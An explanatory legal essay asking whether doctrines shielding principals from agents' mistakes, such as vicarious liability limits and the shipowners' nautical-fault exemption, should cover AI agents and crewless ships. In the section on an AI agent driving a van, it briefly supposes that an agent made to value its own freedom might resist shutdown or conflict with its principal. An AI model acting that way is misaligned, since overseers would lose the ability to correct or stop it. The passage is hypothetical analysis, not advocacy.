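# Should the legal doctrines that shield principals from their agents' mistakes extend to AI agents?

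## Who answers for an agent's mistakes, and what a shield is

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, with the principal's consent and subject to the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, defines agency in much the same way. The usual example of an agent is an employee. If the agent injures a stranger while doing the principal's work, the stranger can normally claim damages from both.

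That rule has long had exceptions. Shipowners, employers and people who hire contractors have all, in some circumstances, avoided paying for harm their agents caused. A shield is any rule that removes all or part of a principal's liability for such harm. Judges and legislators made these rules with human agents in mind, and now have to decide whether to extend them to principals who act through AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little human supervision by taking actions such as sending messages, running code or buying things.

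### What the injured person has to prove

If a delivery firm's driver hits a pedestrian at a crossing and the pedestrian sues the firm, the outcome depends on which of three rules the court applies.

Under a negligence rule, the firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and the pedestrian has to prove that failure, perhaps by showing that the firm hired a driver with a long record of speeding. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a study of how far agency law and economics can guide the treatment of AI, explains that under the Restatement, a principal is liable if its negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent caused foreseeable harm.

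Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong. Hailsham Chambers' *Vicarious Liability*, a guide by English barristers, classes it as strict liability because the principal is liable without being at fault. The rule for employers, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), covers wrongs that employees commit within the scope of employment, meaning acts connected closely enough to the job. A pedestrian hit by a firm's driver therefore doesn't have to show that the firm was careless, but still has to show that the driver was.

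Full strict liability drops that requirement too. The firm pays for the harm its deliveries cause, even if everyone took reasonable care. Common-law courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as blasting, and for some defective products. Three versions of the accident show how the rules differ.

| What happened | Negligence | Vicarious liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm hired a known speeder, who was speeding again | Firm pays | Firm pays | Firm pays |
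| The firm was careful, but the driver was reading a message | Firm does not pay | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| The firm was careful, and a healthy driver fainted without warning | Firm does not pay | Firm does not pay | Firm pays |

The speeder and the driver who was reading a message are also liable. Agents remain personally liable to third parties for their own wrongs even when they act within their authority, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. The pedestrian therefore has two possible defendants.

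### Why a careful principal pays

A rule that makes a careful firm pay for its driver's mistake needs a justification, and judges have admitted that the rule did not begin with one. Lord Pearce, quoted in Fairclough's (2012) preview of *The Catholic Child Welfare Society v Various Claimants*, traced the doctrine to "social convenience and rough justice". He reasoned that the master had hired the servant, presumably for his own benefit, and was presumably better able to pay.

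Lord Phillips gave a fuller list of reasons when the UK Supreme Court decided that case, and the court took up his list four years later in *Cox v Ministry of Justice*. Applied to the van, the first reason is that the firm is more likely than the driver to have money or insurance. The driver was also acting on the firm's behalf, and deliveries are part of its business. The firm created the risk by sending the driver out, and it had some control over the driver. Economists of law add that liability helps prevent accidents, because a firm that expects to pay has reason to check licences, train its drivers and set schedules that leave time to stop at crossings.

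These reasons do not all carry the same weight. According to Scottish Legal News' *Prison service vicariously liable for prisoner's tort*, Lord Reed said in *Cox* that the ability to pay would seldom matter by itself. He also thought that control had lost some of its old importance, since few modern employers direct exactly how each employee does the job. The reasons he did not discount apply whether or not the agent is human: the agent acted for the firm, in the firm's business, and exposed others to a risk the firm had created.

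### Four kinds of shield

Suppose the pedestrian's losses come to $1 million and the driver can pay only $50,000. Without a shield, the firm pays the remaining $950,000.

One kind of shield exempts the principal from liability for the agent's fault, even though the agent was doing the work the principal assigned. The classic case is the nautical-fault exemption, which frees a sea carrier from liability for cargo loss caused by its crew's errors in navigating or managing the ship. A similar rule for vans would excuse the firm whenever a driver misjudged a turn. The firm would still be liable for bad brakes, but the pedestrian hit by a distracted driver would collect $50,000 from the driver and nothing from the firm.

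Other shields limit the acts or the agents for which a principal is liable. Under the American Law Institute's text, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who borrows the van to visit a friend is probably outside that scope. A client is also usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, someone hired for a result who controls how the work is done. According to *Beyond master-servant*, a critique of vicarious liability, the doctrine encourages organisations to hire contractors who are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe.

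A cap limits the damages but doesn't bar the claim. If the law capped the firm's liability at $300,000, the pedestrian could prove everything and still recover only $350,000, including $50,000 from the driver.

Finally, the law can give a principal a defence for taking precautions. A legislature might free the delivery firm from liability if it had checked its drivers' records, fitted speed limiters and reviewed complaints. When the law sets such conditions in advance, the protection is called a safe harbour. In the United States, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a similar bill in December 2023, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. It would have made defendants strictly liable for certain breaches of securities law involving AI, with no need to prove a guilty state of mind, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the breaches. Such a defence makes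 strict liability close to negligence, except that the defendant has to prove it took care.

### An AI agent at the wheel

Now let an AI agent drive the van. It misreads the crossing and hits the pedestrian, who looks for someone to sue.

An AI agent cannot itself be held liable for its mistakes. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as the actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. An AI agent also has no bank account from which a court could collect damages. Kolt observes that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but an agent that valued its own money might come into conflict with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

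If the law exempts a firm from liability for a human driver's mistakes, an injured pedestrian can still sue the driver, but if an AI agent was driving, there is no driver to sue. The pedestrian may lose little money as a result, since few drivers could pay for a serious injury anyway. The loss of deterrence is probably larger, because a human driver who could lose a licence, a job or some savings has reasons to drive carefully regardless of what the firm owes.

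Polinsky and Shavell, two economists of law, worked out how penalties on employees and on firms should fit together. They start from the idea that the state can sometimes punish an employee more heavily than the firm could, and so induce more care. The firm ends up bearing part of that penalty, because employees who risk fines demand higher wages. If the harm is *h* and the employee pays a fine *f*, the firm's best level of liability is therefore *h* − *f*, so that the two payments add up to the harm. With an AI agent *f* is zero, so under the same formula the firm is liable for all of *h*. If a shield then reduces what the firm owes, nobody in the accident faces that part of the cost, unless some other company behind the AI agent has to pay it.

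Other companies may well be involved. The developer trained the model that the AI agent runs on. The deployer, here the delivery firm, put the agent to work for its own purposes. The user, perhaps a dispatcher at the firm, gives the agent its instructions. Someone who runs an AI agent for personal errands is both deployer and user. Cheong and colleagues add the companies that host the model and those that build software around it. They argue that having so many parties breaks the simple pairing of one principal with one agent that agency law relies on.

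A claim can still succeed when there is more than one principal. In the *Catholic Child Welfare Society* case, 170 men brought claims over alleged abuse at a residential school. The UK Supreme Court (2012) held that a religious institute shared vicarious liability with the school's managers, although only the managers had employment contracts with the brothers who taught there. For AI agents, Kolt suggests allocating liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Both considerations are among the traditional reasons for vicarious liability, applied here to choosing among principals. People can still dispute who the principal is, much as they can when a firm hires contractors.

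A harder case is an AI agent with no identifiable principal. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that earlier nonhuman legal persons, from the corporation to the Hindu idol, acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes without any such human. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) describes work by researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who compare AI systems with accountable owners to dogs, and dangerous ones without them to wolves. The van has an owner, so it belongs with the dogs, and the remaining question is what its owner owes.

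### Tool or agent

The Restatement rejects treating an AI agent as the firm's agent in the legal sense and applying respondeat superior. Under one of its official comments, which Kolt quotes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person, meaning someone or something able to hold rights and owe obligations, can be an agent. She gives a program the same legal status as a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user cannot compare it to an employee on a "frolic", a personal detour for which the employer is not liable.

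Treating an AI agent as a tool works well for contracts. A Connecticut statute, for instance, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. But it leaves a gap for accidents, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent and a tool can't commit one. If a human driver reads a message and hits someone, the firm pays even if it was careful. If an AI agent makes an equally bad mistake, there is no careless driver, and the accident starts to look like the one in which the driver fainted. Nobody pays unless the pedestrian can show that the firm or the developer was careless or that the product was defective. So calling the AI agent a tool takes away one of the firm's shields but may protect it from vicarious liability.

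Scholars disagree about whether the Restatement's position should last. Kolt finds that a significant number support it, but notes that the drafters wrote "at present" and cited only one article in support. Matthew Scherer opposes it, arguing that agency law already expects agents to have discretion and sometimes to defy instructions. Under one compromise, the case for applying agency law would grow stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would not apply agency law directly, but use it as a list of harms to avoid. They rely on engineering to prevent those harms, for example through the interfaces that control what an AI agent can do on other companies' systems.

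In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if AI agents have no intentions, people could use them to escape the many legal rules that depend on what the wrongdoer intended. Courts have long faced a similar problem with people whose intentions they can't observe and with corporations, which have no minds. They either presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, or measure conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would close the gap by applying both approaches to AI and holding the people and companies behind it responsible.

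They also explain why AI should not be judged by more lenient, subjective tests. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The law uses this test because a rule that was stricter on speakers would scare people away from public debate, but a program has no freedom of speech to protect.

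Ayres and Balkin describe three routes to a human defendant. Principals answer for what AI agents do on their behalf. They also answer for careless training or supervision, and those who design a risky program answer much as the maker of a defective product would. Those who host a program for others to use answer for foreseeable risks they failed to reduce. In all three, Ayres and Balkin hold that nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They would allow a defence in copyright, treating an AI company's practices as fair use if it took reasonable steps against infringement, such as filtering its model's outputs.

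Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a different view of intention. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They too would attribute that conduct to others without making the AI a legal person. This dispute matters for fraud or defamation, but much less for the van, since a careless driver does not intend to hit anyone.

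The outcome for the van depends on which objective standard applies, and Ayres and Balkin are less definite about that. They allow for negligence, strict liability or the highest level of care, depending on the setting. For defamation they choose negligence in design and training, and compare a language model to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist. If that standard applied to the van, the pedestrian may recover nothing when the firm and the developer were both careful, although the firm would have had to pay for the same mistake by a human driver. The firm would then have reduced its liability by replacing the driver, which is the result Ayres and Balkin set out to prevent. To avoid it, a court would have to compare the AI agent's driving with that of a careful human driver, and hold the firm liable whenever the agent fell short.

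## The nautical-fault exemption for shipowners

Few doctrines protect a principal as completely as the nautical-fault exemption. A cargo owner can prove that the captain was careless and still recover nothing from the carrier, meaning the shipowner or charterer who contracts to carry the goods. Under Article IV(2)(a) of the Hague Rules, a 1924 treaty on goods carried by sea, the carrier is not responsible for loss resulting from the "act, neglect, or default" of the master (captain), a mariner, a pilot or the carrier's servants (employees) "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". States kept the exemption when they amended the treaty in 1968 to make the Hague-Visby Rules.

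The exemption covers only cargo claims. If the ship hits another vessel, that vessel's owner can claim under the ordinary law of fault, which has governed collisions for centuries (Carey 2023, *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*). Most cargo owners insure their goods, so the exemption often determines which of two insurers pays.

### From bills of lading to the Hague Rules

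Older law gave shipowners no such protection. According to *The nautical fault defence* (Maelicke, 2000), Roman law held carriers liable for loss and damage because they could best take precautions and because a merchant might never learn how the goods were lost or whom to blame. Nineteenth-century common law was nearly as strict. A sea carrier paid for lost cargo even if it had been careful, with a few exceptions such as acts of God, enemy action and defects in the goods.

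Carriers responded by rewriting the bill of lading, the document that serves as a receipt for the cargo and records the terms of carriage. They listed exceptions for theft, leakage, frost, rust, strikes and much else, and many also excluded liability for their own negligence. English courts enforced these clauses on the principle of freedom of contract, but American courts would not let carriers exclude liability for negligence.

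The US Congress wrote a compromise into the Harter Act of 1893. Section 1 made it unlawful for a bill of lading to excuse negligence in loading, stowing, looking after or delivering the cargo. In return, under Section 3, a carrier that had used due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to make its ship seaworthy was not liable for faults or errors in navigation or in the management of the vessel. A ship is seaworthy if its structure, crew, equipment and plans are fit for the voyage and the cargo.

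For about thirty years American law differed from that of most other countries. In 1921 a committee of the International Law Association drafted common rules at The Hague, based largely on the Harter Act, and states signed the treaty in 1924. Britain enacted it at once and the United States in 1936. By the start of the Second World War most shipping nations had adopted it.

Sir Norman Hill, who spoke for the shipowners in the negotiations, asked for words that he said had appeared in British bills of lading "from time immemorial". He was exaggerating, since Maelicke finds no nautical-fault defence in the medieval sea codes or the French commercial code of 1807.

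### Distance and the bargain

One justification for the exemption was that owners could not control a ship at sea. When Congress passed the Harter Act, an owner often had no way of reaching a vessel after it left port. English judges were still making the point in 1965, when Lord Justice Sellers said in *The Lady Gwendolyn* that navigation was "so much in the hands of the master, officers and crew" that an owner would seldom be personally at fault for it.

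The owner in that case, the brewer Guinness, was still at fault. Its captain habitually relied on radar to steam fast through fog, and managers who read the ship's logs would have noticed. The dispute concerned a cap on the owner's total liability rather than the exemption, but it shows that an owner could influence navigation from an office even then. Owners can now track a ship's position and speed by satellite and speak to its captain at any hour, so distance is a much weaker reason for the exemption.

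The other justification was a commercial bargain, which does not depend on the state of communications. Hill called Article IV "the shipowners' clause". His side had accepted Article III, which requires carriers to use due diligence to make the ship seaworthy and to look after the cargo properly and carefully. In exchange, it wanted protection from liability for navigation. *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Carey, 2026) treats this compromise as a separate ground for the rule. If carriers received the exemption in exchange for accepting the seaworthiness duty, a carrier that has neglected the duty has no claim to the exemption, and much of the case law enforces that condition.

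### How a cargo claim runs

Suppose a ship carrying grain worth $10 million strikes a reef halfway through its voyage, and seawater ruins the grain. In a 1951 case, *Minister of Food v Reardon Smith Line*, Mr Justice McNair set out what Carey calls the conventional order of proof:

1. The cargo owner shows that the carrier received the grain in good condition and delivered it damaged.
2. The carrier pleads the exemption and proves that careless navigation caused the damage. It is in the unusual position of having to prove its own captain's mistake.
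3. The cargo owner can defeat the exemption by proving that the ship was unseaworthy and that this caused the loss.
4. The carrier can answer by proving that, up to the moment of sailing, it used due diligence to make the ship seaworthy.

If the carrier succeeds at the last step, it pays nothing. If it fails, it loses the exemption and owes damages. The Hague-Visby Rules limit those damages by package or weight and generally require the cargo owner to sue within a year.

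Lawyers disagree about this order. Maelicke includes due diligence among the things the carrier must prove before it can rely on the exemption. Others argue that *Volcafe* (2018) made the four-step route obsolete. In that case, the UK Supreme Court held that a carrier sued for failing to look after cargo must disprove negligence. The order matters because the carrier usually has the maintenance records, crew files and charts, so a cargo owner who has to prove unseaworthiness starts with little evidence.

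The timing of the seaworthiness duty matters even more, because under the Hague and Hague-Visby Rules the duty ends when the voyage begins. If a competent crew damages a sound ship on the third day out, the carrier has already done what Article III(1) requires and can still use the exemption.

### Managing the ship or caring for the cargo

The exemption covers the navigation and management of the ship but not the care of the cargo, and many jobs on board affect both. *The Canadian Highlander*, which the House of Lords decided in 1929, is the leading case on the difference. The ship was carrying tinplate from Swansea to Vancouver and stopped in Liverpool for repairs. Workers left the hatches open without proper covers, and rain damaged the tinplate.

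The carrier argued that looking after hatches was part of managing the ship. The Lords disagreed and adopted a test from Lord Justice Greer's dissent in the court below. Under that test, the carrier is liable if the loss comes mainly from a failure to take care of the cargo, but the exemption applies if it comes from a failure to take care of the ship, even though the cargo suffers. The hatch covers were there to keep the cargo dry, so the carrier had to pay.

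In *The Rodney* (1900), a crewman damaged a pipe while trying to drain water from the crew's quarters, and the leak spoiled cargo below. The court treated his mistake as a fault in the management of the ship. Water damaged the cargo in both cases, so the result depended on what the careless person was supposed to be looking after.

### How far the exemption reaches

American courts applying the Harter Act read "navigation" broadly. They included a captain's choice of a bad anchorage, a decision to set out despite a storm warning, and a failure to put into port after damage at sea. But the error must be made by the master, a mariner, a pilot or another servant. A carrier whose own management was negligent cannot use the defence.

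The modern decision most generous to shipowners concerns *The Tasman Pioneer*. In 2001 its master, running late, took a narrow passage off the coast of Japan and struck rocks. He sailed on to a sheltered anchorage without immediately calling the coastguard, and told the crew to say that the ship had hit a floating object. Seawater entered the holds, and cargo owners argued that an honest call for help would have saved their goods.

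Two New Zealand courts ruled for the cargo owners because the master had acted to protect himself, and so in their view had not navigated or managed the ship in good faith. The Supreme Court of New Zealand reversed them in 2010, finding no requirement of good faith in Article IV(2)(a). The carrier would have lost its protection if the master had meant to cause the damage, or had acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably follow, but a selfish lie did not meet that test. The carrier therefore kept its exemption, although its agent had made the loss worse by hiding it.

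English courts have meanwhile narrowed the exemption by expanding the duty it depends on. In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), a carrier had sent its ship to reputable repairers before a voyage from Australia. One of their fitters failed to tighten the nuts on some valve covers, and seawater spoiled a cargo of ox tongue. The carrier had no reason to doubt the repairers, but the House of Lords held it liable. A carrier that hires someone else to make the ship seaworthy therefore remains liable if that person is careless.

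Lord Radcliffe said the carrier's responsibility begins only when the ship comes into its "orbit". The carrier is not responsible for a shipbuilder's earlier carelessness if a skilled inspection could not have found the fault.

*The CMA CGM Libra* applied the duty to navigation itself. In May 2011 the container ship left the marked channel outside the Chinese port of Xiamen and ran aground. Its owners asked the cargo owners to share the cost of the rescue under general average, an old rule that divides the expense of saving a voyage among everyone with property at stake. The ship's officers had left a critical navigational warning off the passage plan and the working chart, and some cargo owners refused to pay, arguing that this made the ship unseaworthy when it left port.

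According to Hill Dickinson's *Shipping*, the owners replied that planning a route is navigation, and that a ship is unseaworthy only if an attribute of the ship itself is defective. They lost in three courts. Lord Hamblen, writing for the UK Supreme Court in 2021, held that careless navigation is no defence if it made the ship unseaworthy before departure. The officers who prepared the plan were doing work that the carrier had to do properly, and the carrier was responsible for their carelessness.

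Whether the carrier is liable for an officer's mistake therefore depends on when the officer makes it. The carrier is liable if the officer leaves a shoal off the chart while the ship is at the quay, but exempt if the officer marks the shoal correctly and then forgets it at sea the next night.

Sir Nigel Teare, the trial judge in that case, describes seaworthiness in *Seaworthiness, negligent navigation and safer ships* as an obligation that can grow with safer ways of building, managing and navigating ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recognised in 1999 that every ship should have a passage plan. Passage planning had been a matter of good seamanship, and it eventually became part of what a carrier owes its customers.

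Cargo owners have good reason to look for a failure before departure that led to an error at sea. The *Happy Aras*, a small bulk carrier, grounded on the Turkish coast in March 2023. The facts in the resulting lawsuit, *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC*, look like ordinary careless navigation. The ship turned early, cut a corner and held the wrong course until it ran aground. But according to Stephenson Harwood's *Commodities in Focus Weekly*, the cargo side answered the owners' claim for almost $1.3 million in general average by arguing that the master was incompetent and the passage plan was defective. If a court accepts either argument, it places the failure before the ship sailed.

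### Treaties that dropped the defence

The United Nations has sponsored two treaties that omit the exemption. Under the Hamburg Rules of 1978, the carrier is liable for loss of or damage to goods in its charge unless it proves that it and its servants or agents took all measures that could reasonably be required. The drafters removed the exemption because they thought it protected carriers too much. The Rotterdam Rules of 2008 also omit it and extend the seaworthiness duty to the whole voyage.

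Neither treaty has replaced the old one. The Hamburg Rules came into force in 1992, but Maelicke counted only 25 parties in 1998, none of them a major shipping power. The treaty favoured countries that imported goods and owned few ships, and countries with large fleets did not join. The Rotterdam Rules need twenty ratifications to enter into force and have received only a handful. Carey thinks they are unlikely ever to replace the existing rules.

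Aviation shows that a transport industry can give up such a defence. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline was not liable for damaged goods or baggage if it proved that negligent piloting or navigation caused the damage and that it had otherwise taken all necessary measures. States deleted the defence in the Hague Protocol of 1955. It had always been awkward to use, because an airline that proved its pilot negligent to defeat a cargo claim would have given useful evidence to any passengers hurt in the same crash, whose claims the defence did not cover. Cargo ships carry few passengers or none, so a sea carrier usually risks less by blaming its captain.

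### Is the exemption an anachronism?

The legal scholar Paul Myburgh, whom Carey quotes, wrote in 2009 that the exemption was "an unprincipled anachronism on the verge of extinction" and saw no good reason to keep it, let alone expand it. It is still in force seventeen years later, which may be due more to the difficulty of replacing a treaty than to the merits of the rule.

*One last case for the nautical fault exception?*, a 2026 reply in *Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law*, argues that critics are attacking a broader rule than the one that remains. Courts have expanded seaworthiness so far that, in practice, the exemption protects only against "professional errors by competent seafarers", and only when the carrier has met its duties to organise the voyage properly. Abolishing it now would make carriers pay for losses they had taken every available step to prevent. On this view, reformers would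 have to revise the seaworthiness duty at the same time.

The description of the case law is fair. After *The Muncaster Castle* and *The CMA CGM Libra*, a carrier cannot avoid liability for a ship that was unfit to sail by blaming its repairers or officers. But the conclusion does not follow so easily, because employers on land regularly pay for losses they took every reasonable step to prevent. Respondeat superior makes a delivery firm liable for a well-trained driver's momentary lapse, and shipowners need some further reason to be exempt from the same rule.

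It is also doubtful that a carrier that qualifies for the exemption has taken every available step. A modern owner could warn a captain who strays from the plan, and an owner that watches the ship drift towards a reef and does nothing may well be at fault itself. But if nobody ashore was watching, the duty of seaworthiness in the Hague Rules would not have required them to, because it ends at departure. The Rotterdam Rules would extend that duty through the voyage.

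The bargain is a better argument for the shipowners. Cargo owners deal with carriers by contract, can insure their goods, and may get cheaper freight because they bear the navigational risk. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van has made no such agreement with the van's owner. Removing the exemption while keeping the enlarged seaworthiness duty would let cargo owners keep what they gained in the 1924 compromise and take back what they gave up. Whether that would be unfair depends on how much weight a bargain between two industries should have a century later.

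### Ships without a crew on board

These words are harder to apply to a ship without a crew. The *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship, has worked along the Norwegian coast since 2022. According to Carey, it still carries a crew but uses autonomous systems to prepare for crewless voyages. Companies already operate survey craft of around 12 metres from remote operations centres on land. Larger ships may begin with partial automation. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports plans for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passages.

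In *Autonomous vessels*, Aikens considers it urgent to work out how the Hague-Visby Rules would apply to autonomous ships. He expects the number of these ships to grow considerably by 2030 and beyond, while a new treaty would take a very long time to draft, ratify and bring into force. He also describes the Rules as the only widely accepted convention on the subject, so courts will probably have to apply a text from 1924 to autonomous ships.

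The Rules define a ship as any vessel used to carry goods by sea, which covers vessels with or without people aboard, but seaworthiness is a harder question. In *All Hands off Deck?*, Carey (2017) warned that the lack of a crew might make a ship unseaworthy and so deprive the carrier of its exemptions. Carey (2026) concludes that carriers can meet their duties through remote operation, but still accepts that a ship could be unseaworthy if nobody is aboard to repair a fault.

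Carey would extend the duty to the remote operations centre, which would need backup systems, protection against cyberattacks, and enough competent operators. For human crews, competence requires more than certificates. English judges have asked whether a seafarer had a "disabling want of skill" or of knowledge, and one added that a qualified officer may lack the will to use that skill or knowledge. A remote operator who could not handle the software would presumably fail the same test.

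The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. Under the Code, every autonomous or remotely operated cargo ship it covers should have a human master, whatever its mode of operation, and the master should be able to intervene when necessary. The master may be ashore. Carey notes that one person could be master of three or four ships at once.

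The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee planned to start work in December 2026 on a framework for gathering experience with the Code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

Friedman (2026) reviewed an advanced draft of the code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* and saw a tension in this approach. The draft defined autonomous functions as those that work without human intervention but also required human oversight of them, which left it unclear whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

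The Code also defines an "agent" as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. This differs sharply from the American Law Institute's position that a computer program cannot be an agent, but the Code's definition serves an operational purpose. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz stresses that the Code does not settle civil liability or specify to whom the software's conduct is legally attributed. Courts still have to decide these questions under the Hague-Visby Rules.

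### Software at the helm

Teare and Carey disagree about how the exemption applies when software makes the mistake. According to Teare, if the software had a defect, the ship was presumably unseaworthy, but the owner breached its duty only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. If the software was sound and the AI simply made a mistake, Teare suggests that a court might treat the computer like a human officer on watch and call the mistake negligent navigation, in which case the exemption could protect the carrier.

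He expects software engineers to replace ship's masters as the expert witnesses in such cases. They would have to say whether the owner should have realised, through careful and skilled monitoring, that the software was unfit. The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023) reports that he told insurance specialists in London he suspected such negligence would be difficult to establish. Under his approach, therefore, a cargo owner would often go unpaid whichever kind of error the engineers found.

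Carey notes that the exemption's wording covers the acts of a master, mariner, pilot or servant, and software is none of these unless the law gives it legal personality. If software alone was navigating, its failure is a system failure. That may indicate that the ship was unseaworthy, or a court may class it as a latent defect, meaning one that reasonable care would not have revealed. Carey adds that applying the exemption to software would be controversial because two later treaties have dropped it.

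To test both views, suppose the grain ship is crossing the open ocean with a sound passage plan and no one on the bridge. It changes course to avoid some fishing boats, passes too close to a charted reef and runs aground.

| Who was navigating | Teare | Carey |
|---|---|---|
| A remote human master steered and misjudged the reef | Carrier exempt | Carrier exempt |
| Software steered, and a remote master carelessly ignored an alarm | Carrier probably exempt | Carrier probably exempt |
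| Software steered, and no human was in a position to intervene | Carrier exempt if the AI made a mistake; if the software was defective, carrier liable only if it should have found the defect | No exemption; carrier liable unless it proves another defence |

The exemption changes little when a human master steers the ship remotely from shore. Teare says that an operator ashore who commands a vessel negligently commits negligent navigation, and Carey would treat the same person as the master or another servant of the carrier. This result is odd given the exemption's history, because an owner that could not reach its ship in 1893 had some excuse for its captain's errors, but an owner can now have the same defence even when the captain works in the same building.

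The second row of the table is an inference from what both writers say about human error. A master who ignores an alarm has neglected the navigation of the ship, even if software was steering. The Code requires a human master, so the exemption could still apply in many cases where an AI system made the original mistake.

It would not do so if the master never had a real chance to act, for example because the alarm came ten seconds before impact or the same person was dealing with trouble on three other ships. Da Luz calls this a capability gap, in which someone holds the responsibility but lacks the information, time or means to carry it out. The cargo owner could then argue that the remote centre had too few operators, or a poor alarm system, when the ship left port. That would be unseaworthiness, and the carrier would have to prove due diligence.

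### Mistake or defect

When no human is to blame, Teare's answer depends on distinguishing a mistake from a defect. Courts know how to do this with people. A competent officer can make an isolated mistake, while an incompetent officer has a shortcoming that a prudent owner who knew of it would have corrected before sending the ship to sea.

Software is harder to divide in this way. Unless it changes during the voyage, the program that misjudged the reef is the same one that left port, and it may well repeat the error in the same conditions. A cargo owner would argue that the flaw was there from the start. The carrier would answer that human officers also leave port with limited skill, and that nobody calls a ship unseaworthy because its navigator might make a mistake.

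Courts could compare a navigation system's accident rate with that of competent officers in similar waters. If the system's rate is higher, a prudent owner would not sail with it. If the rate is lower, the system's occasional failures look more like the errors that the exemption was meant to cover. This comparison is consistent with the Code, whose goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Carey expects courts to measure remote operations against the Code, much as they measure passage plans against the IMO's guidelines.

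*The Muncaster Castle* could also matter here. A carrier that buys a ship with a hidden flaw in its navigation software may escape liability if a skilled inspection would have missed it. But the carrier should be liable if the supplier carelessly installs an update in port between voyages, when the ship is already in the carrier's service. The supplier is then in much the same position as the fitter who left the nuts loose. If the supplier sends the update mid-voyage, the seaworthiness duty under the Hague-Visby Rules has already ended.

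### What the carrier can still plead

On Carey's reading, the carrier loses the exemption but could still avoid liability, because Article IV also excuses losses from latent defects. Carey doubts that this extends to navigation software, because marine insurers have confined the idea to physical defects. The carrier's prospects are better when cargo-handling software fails without making the ship unseaworthy, provided the carrier has tested, updated and secured it. Other lawyers have argued that nobody could expect a carrier to check every line of code, and that a machine-learning system may be impossible for any human to understand. Lord Hodson's reasoning in *The Muncaster Castle* may answer them. He acknowledged that ships had become increasingly complicated since the days of sail, but saw this as no reason to treat shipowners more leniently.

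Article IV(2)(q) excuses losses from any other cause if the carrier proves that neither its own fault nor that of its agents or servants contributed. Carriers rarely succeed with this defence. But if software is not a servant, so that the nautical-fault exemption doesn't cover its errors, a carrier whose people were all careful can argue under (q) that no servant was at fault. The cargo owner might reply that the supplier was the carrier's agent and wrote the software carelessly.

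A careful carrier could therefore escape liability on either view, and much of the difference lies in who has to prove what. On Teare's approach, the carrier shows that the AI navigated badly, and under the conventional order of proof the cargo owner must then prove that the software was unfit at departure. On Carey's approach, the carrier must prove from the start that it was not at fault. Carey thinks the burden belongs with the carrier, which holds the voyage records and sensor data. The Code recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, but it provides for access by maritime authorities and accident investigators, so a cargo owner would probably have to obtain the logs through litigation.

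The cargo owner may also be able to sue someone other than the carrier. Suing the captain personally would not avoid the exemption, because the Hague-Visby Rules let employees use the carrier's defences. Independent contractors cannot use those defences, so an outside firm running the remote centre might have to pay for a navigational error when the carrier would not, as Barış Soyer, Andrew Tettenborn and George Leloudas point out in a study Carey cites. The firm may try to recover the money from the shipowner. A standard management contract for autonomous ships, published by the shipping association BIMCO, limits what the manager owes the shipowner for most kinds of negligence to ten times its annual fee.

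### Proposals for crewless ships

Ozdel (2022), in *Reconceptualising the Nautical Fault Exception in the Fog of Emerging Technologies*, proposes keeping an adapted form of the exemption by giving autonomous systems legal personhood for this purpose. The law could then continue to divide risk between carriers and cargo owners when software takes over an employee's tasks. Ozdel considers this approach especially suitable where the law has already struck a careful balance.

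This would remove Carey's objection that software cannot be a servant. It would also be an unusual use of personhood, protecting the principal rather than creating a new defendant able to pay damages. The proposal is persuasive only if the balance is worth preserving. The seaworthiness half of the bargain would survive, but the argument from distance would not, since an owner chooses the navigation software, can test it before departure and can receive its data throughout the voyage. Unlike a captain, the software would also have no life or licence to lose if the ship ran aground.

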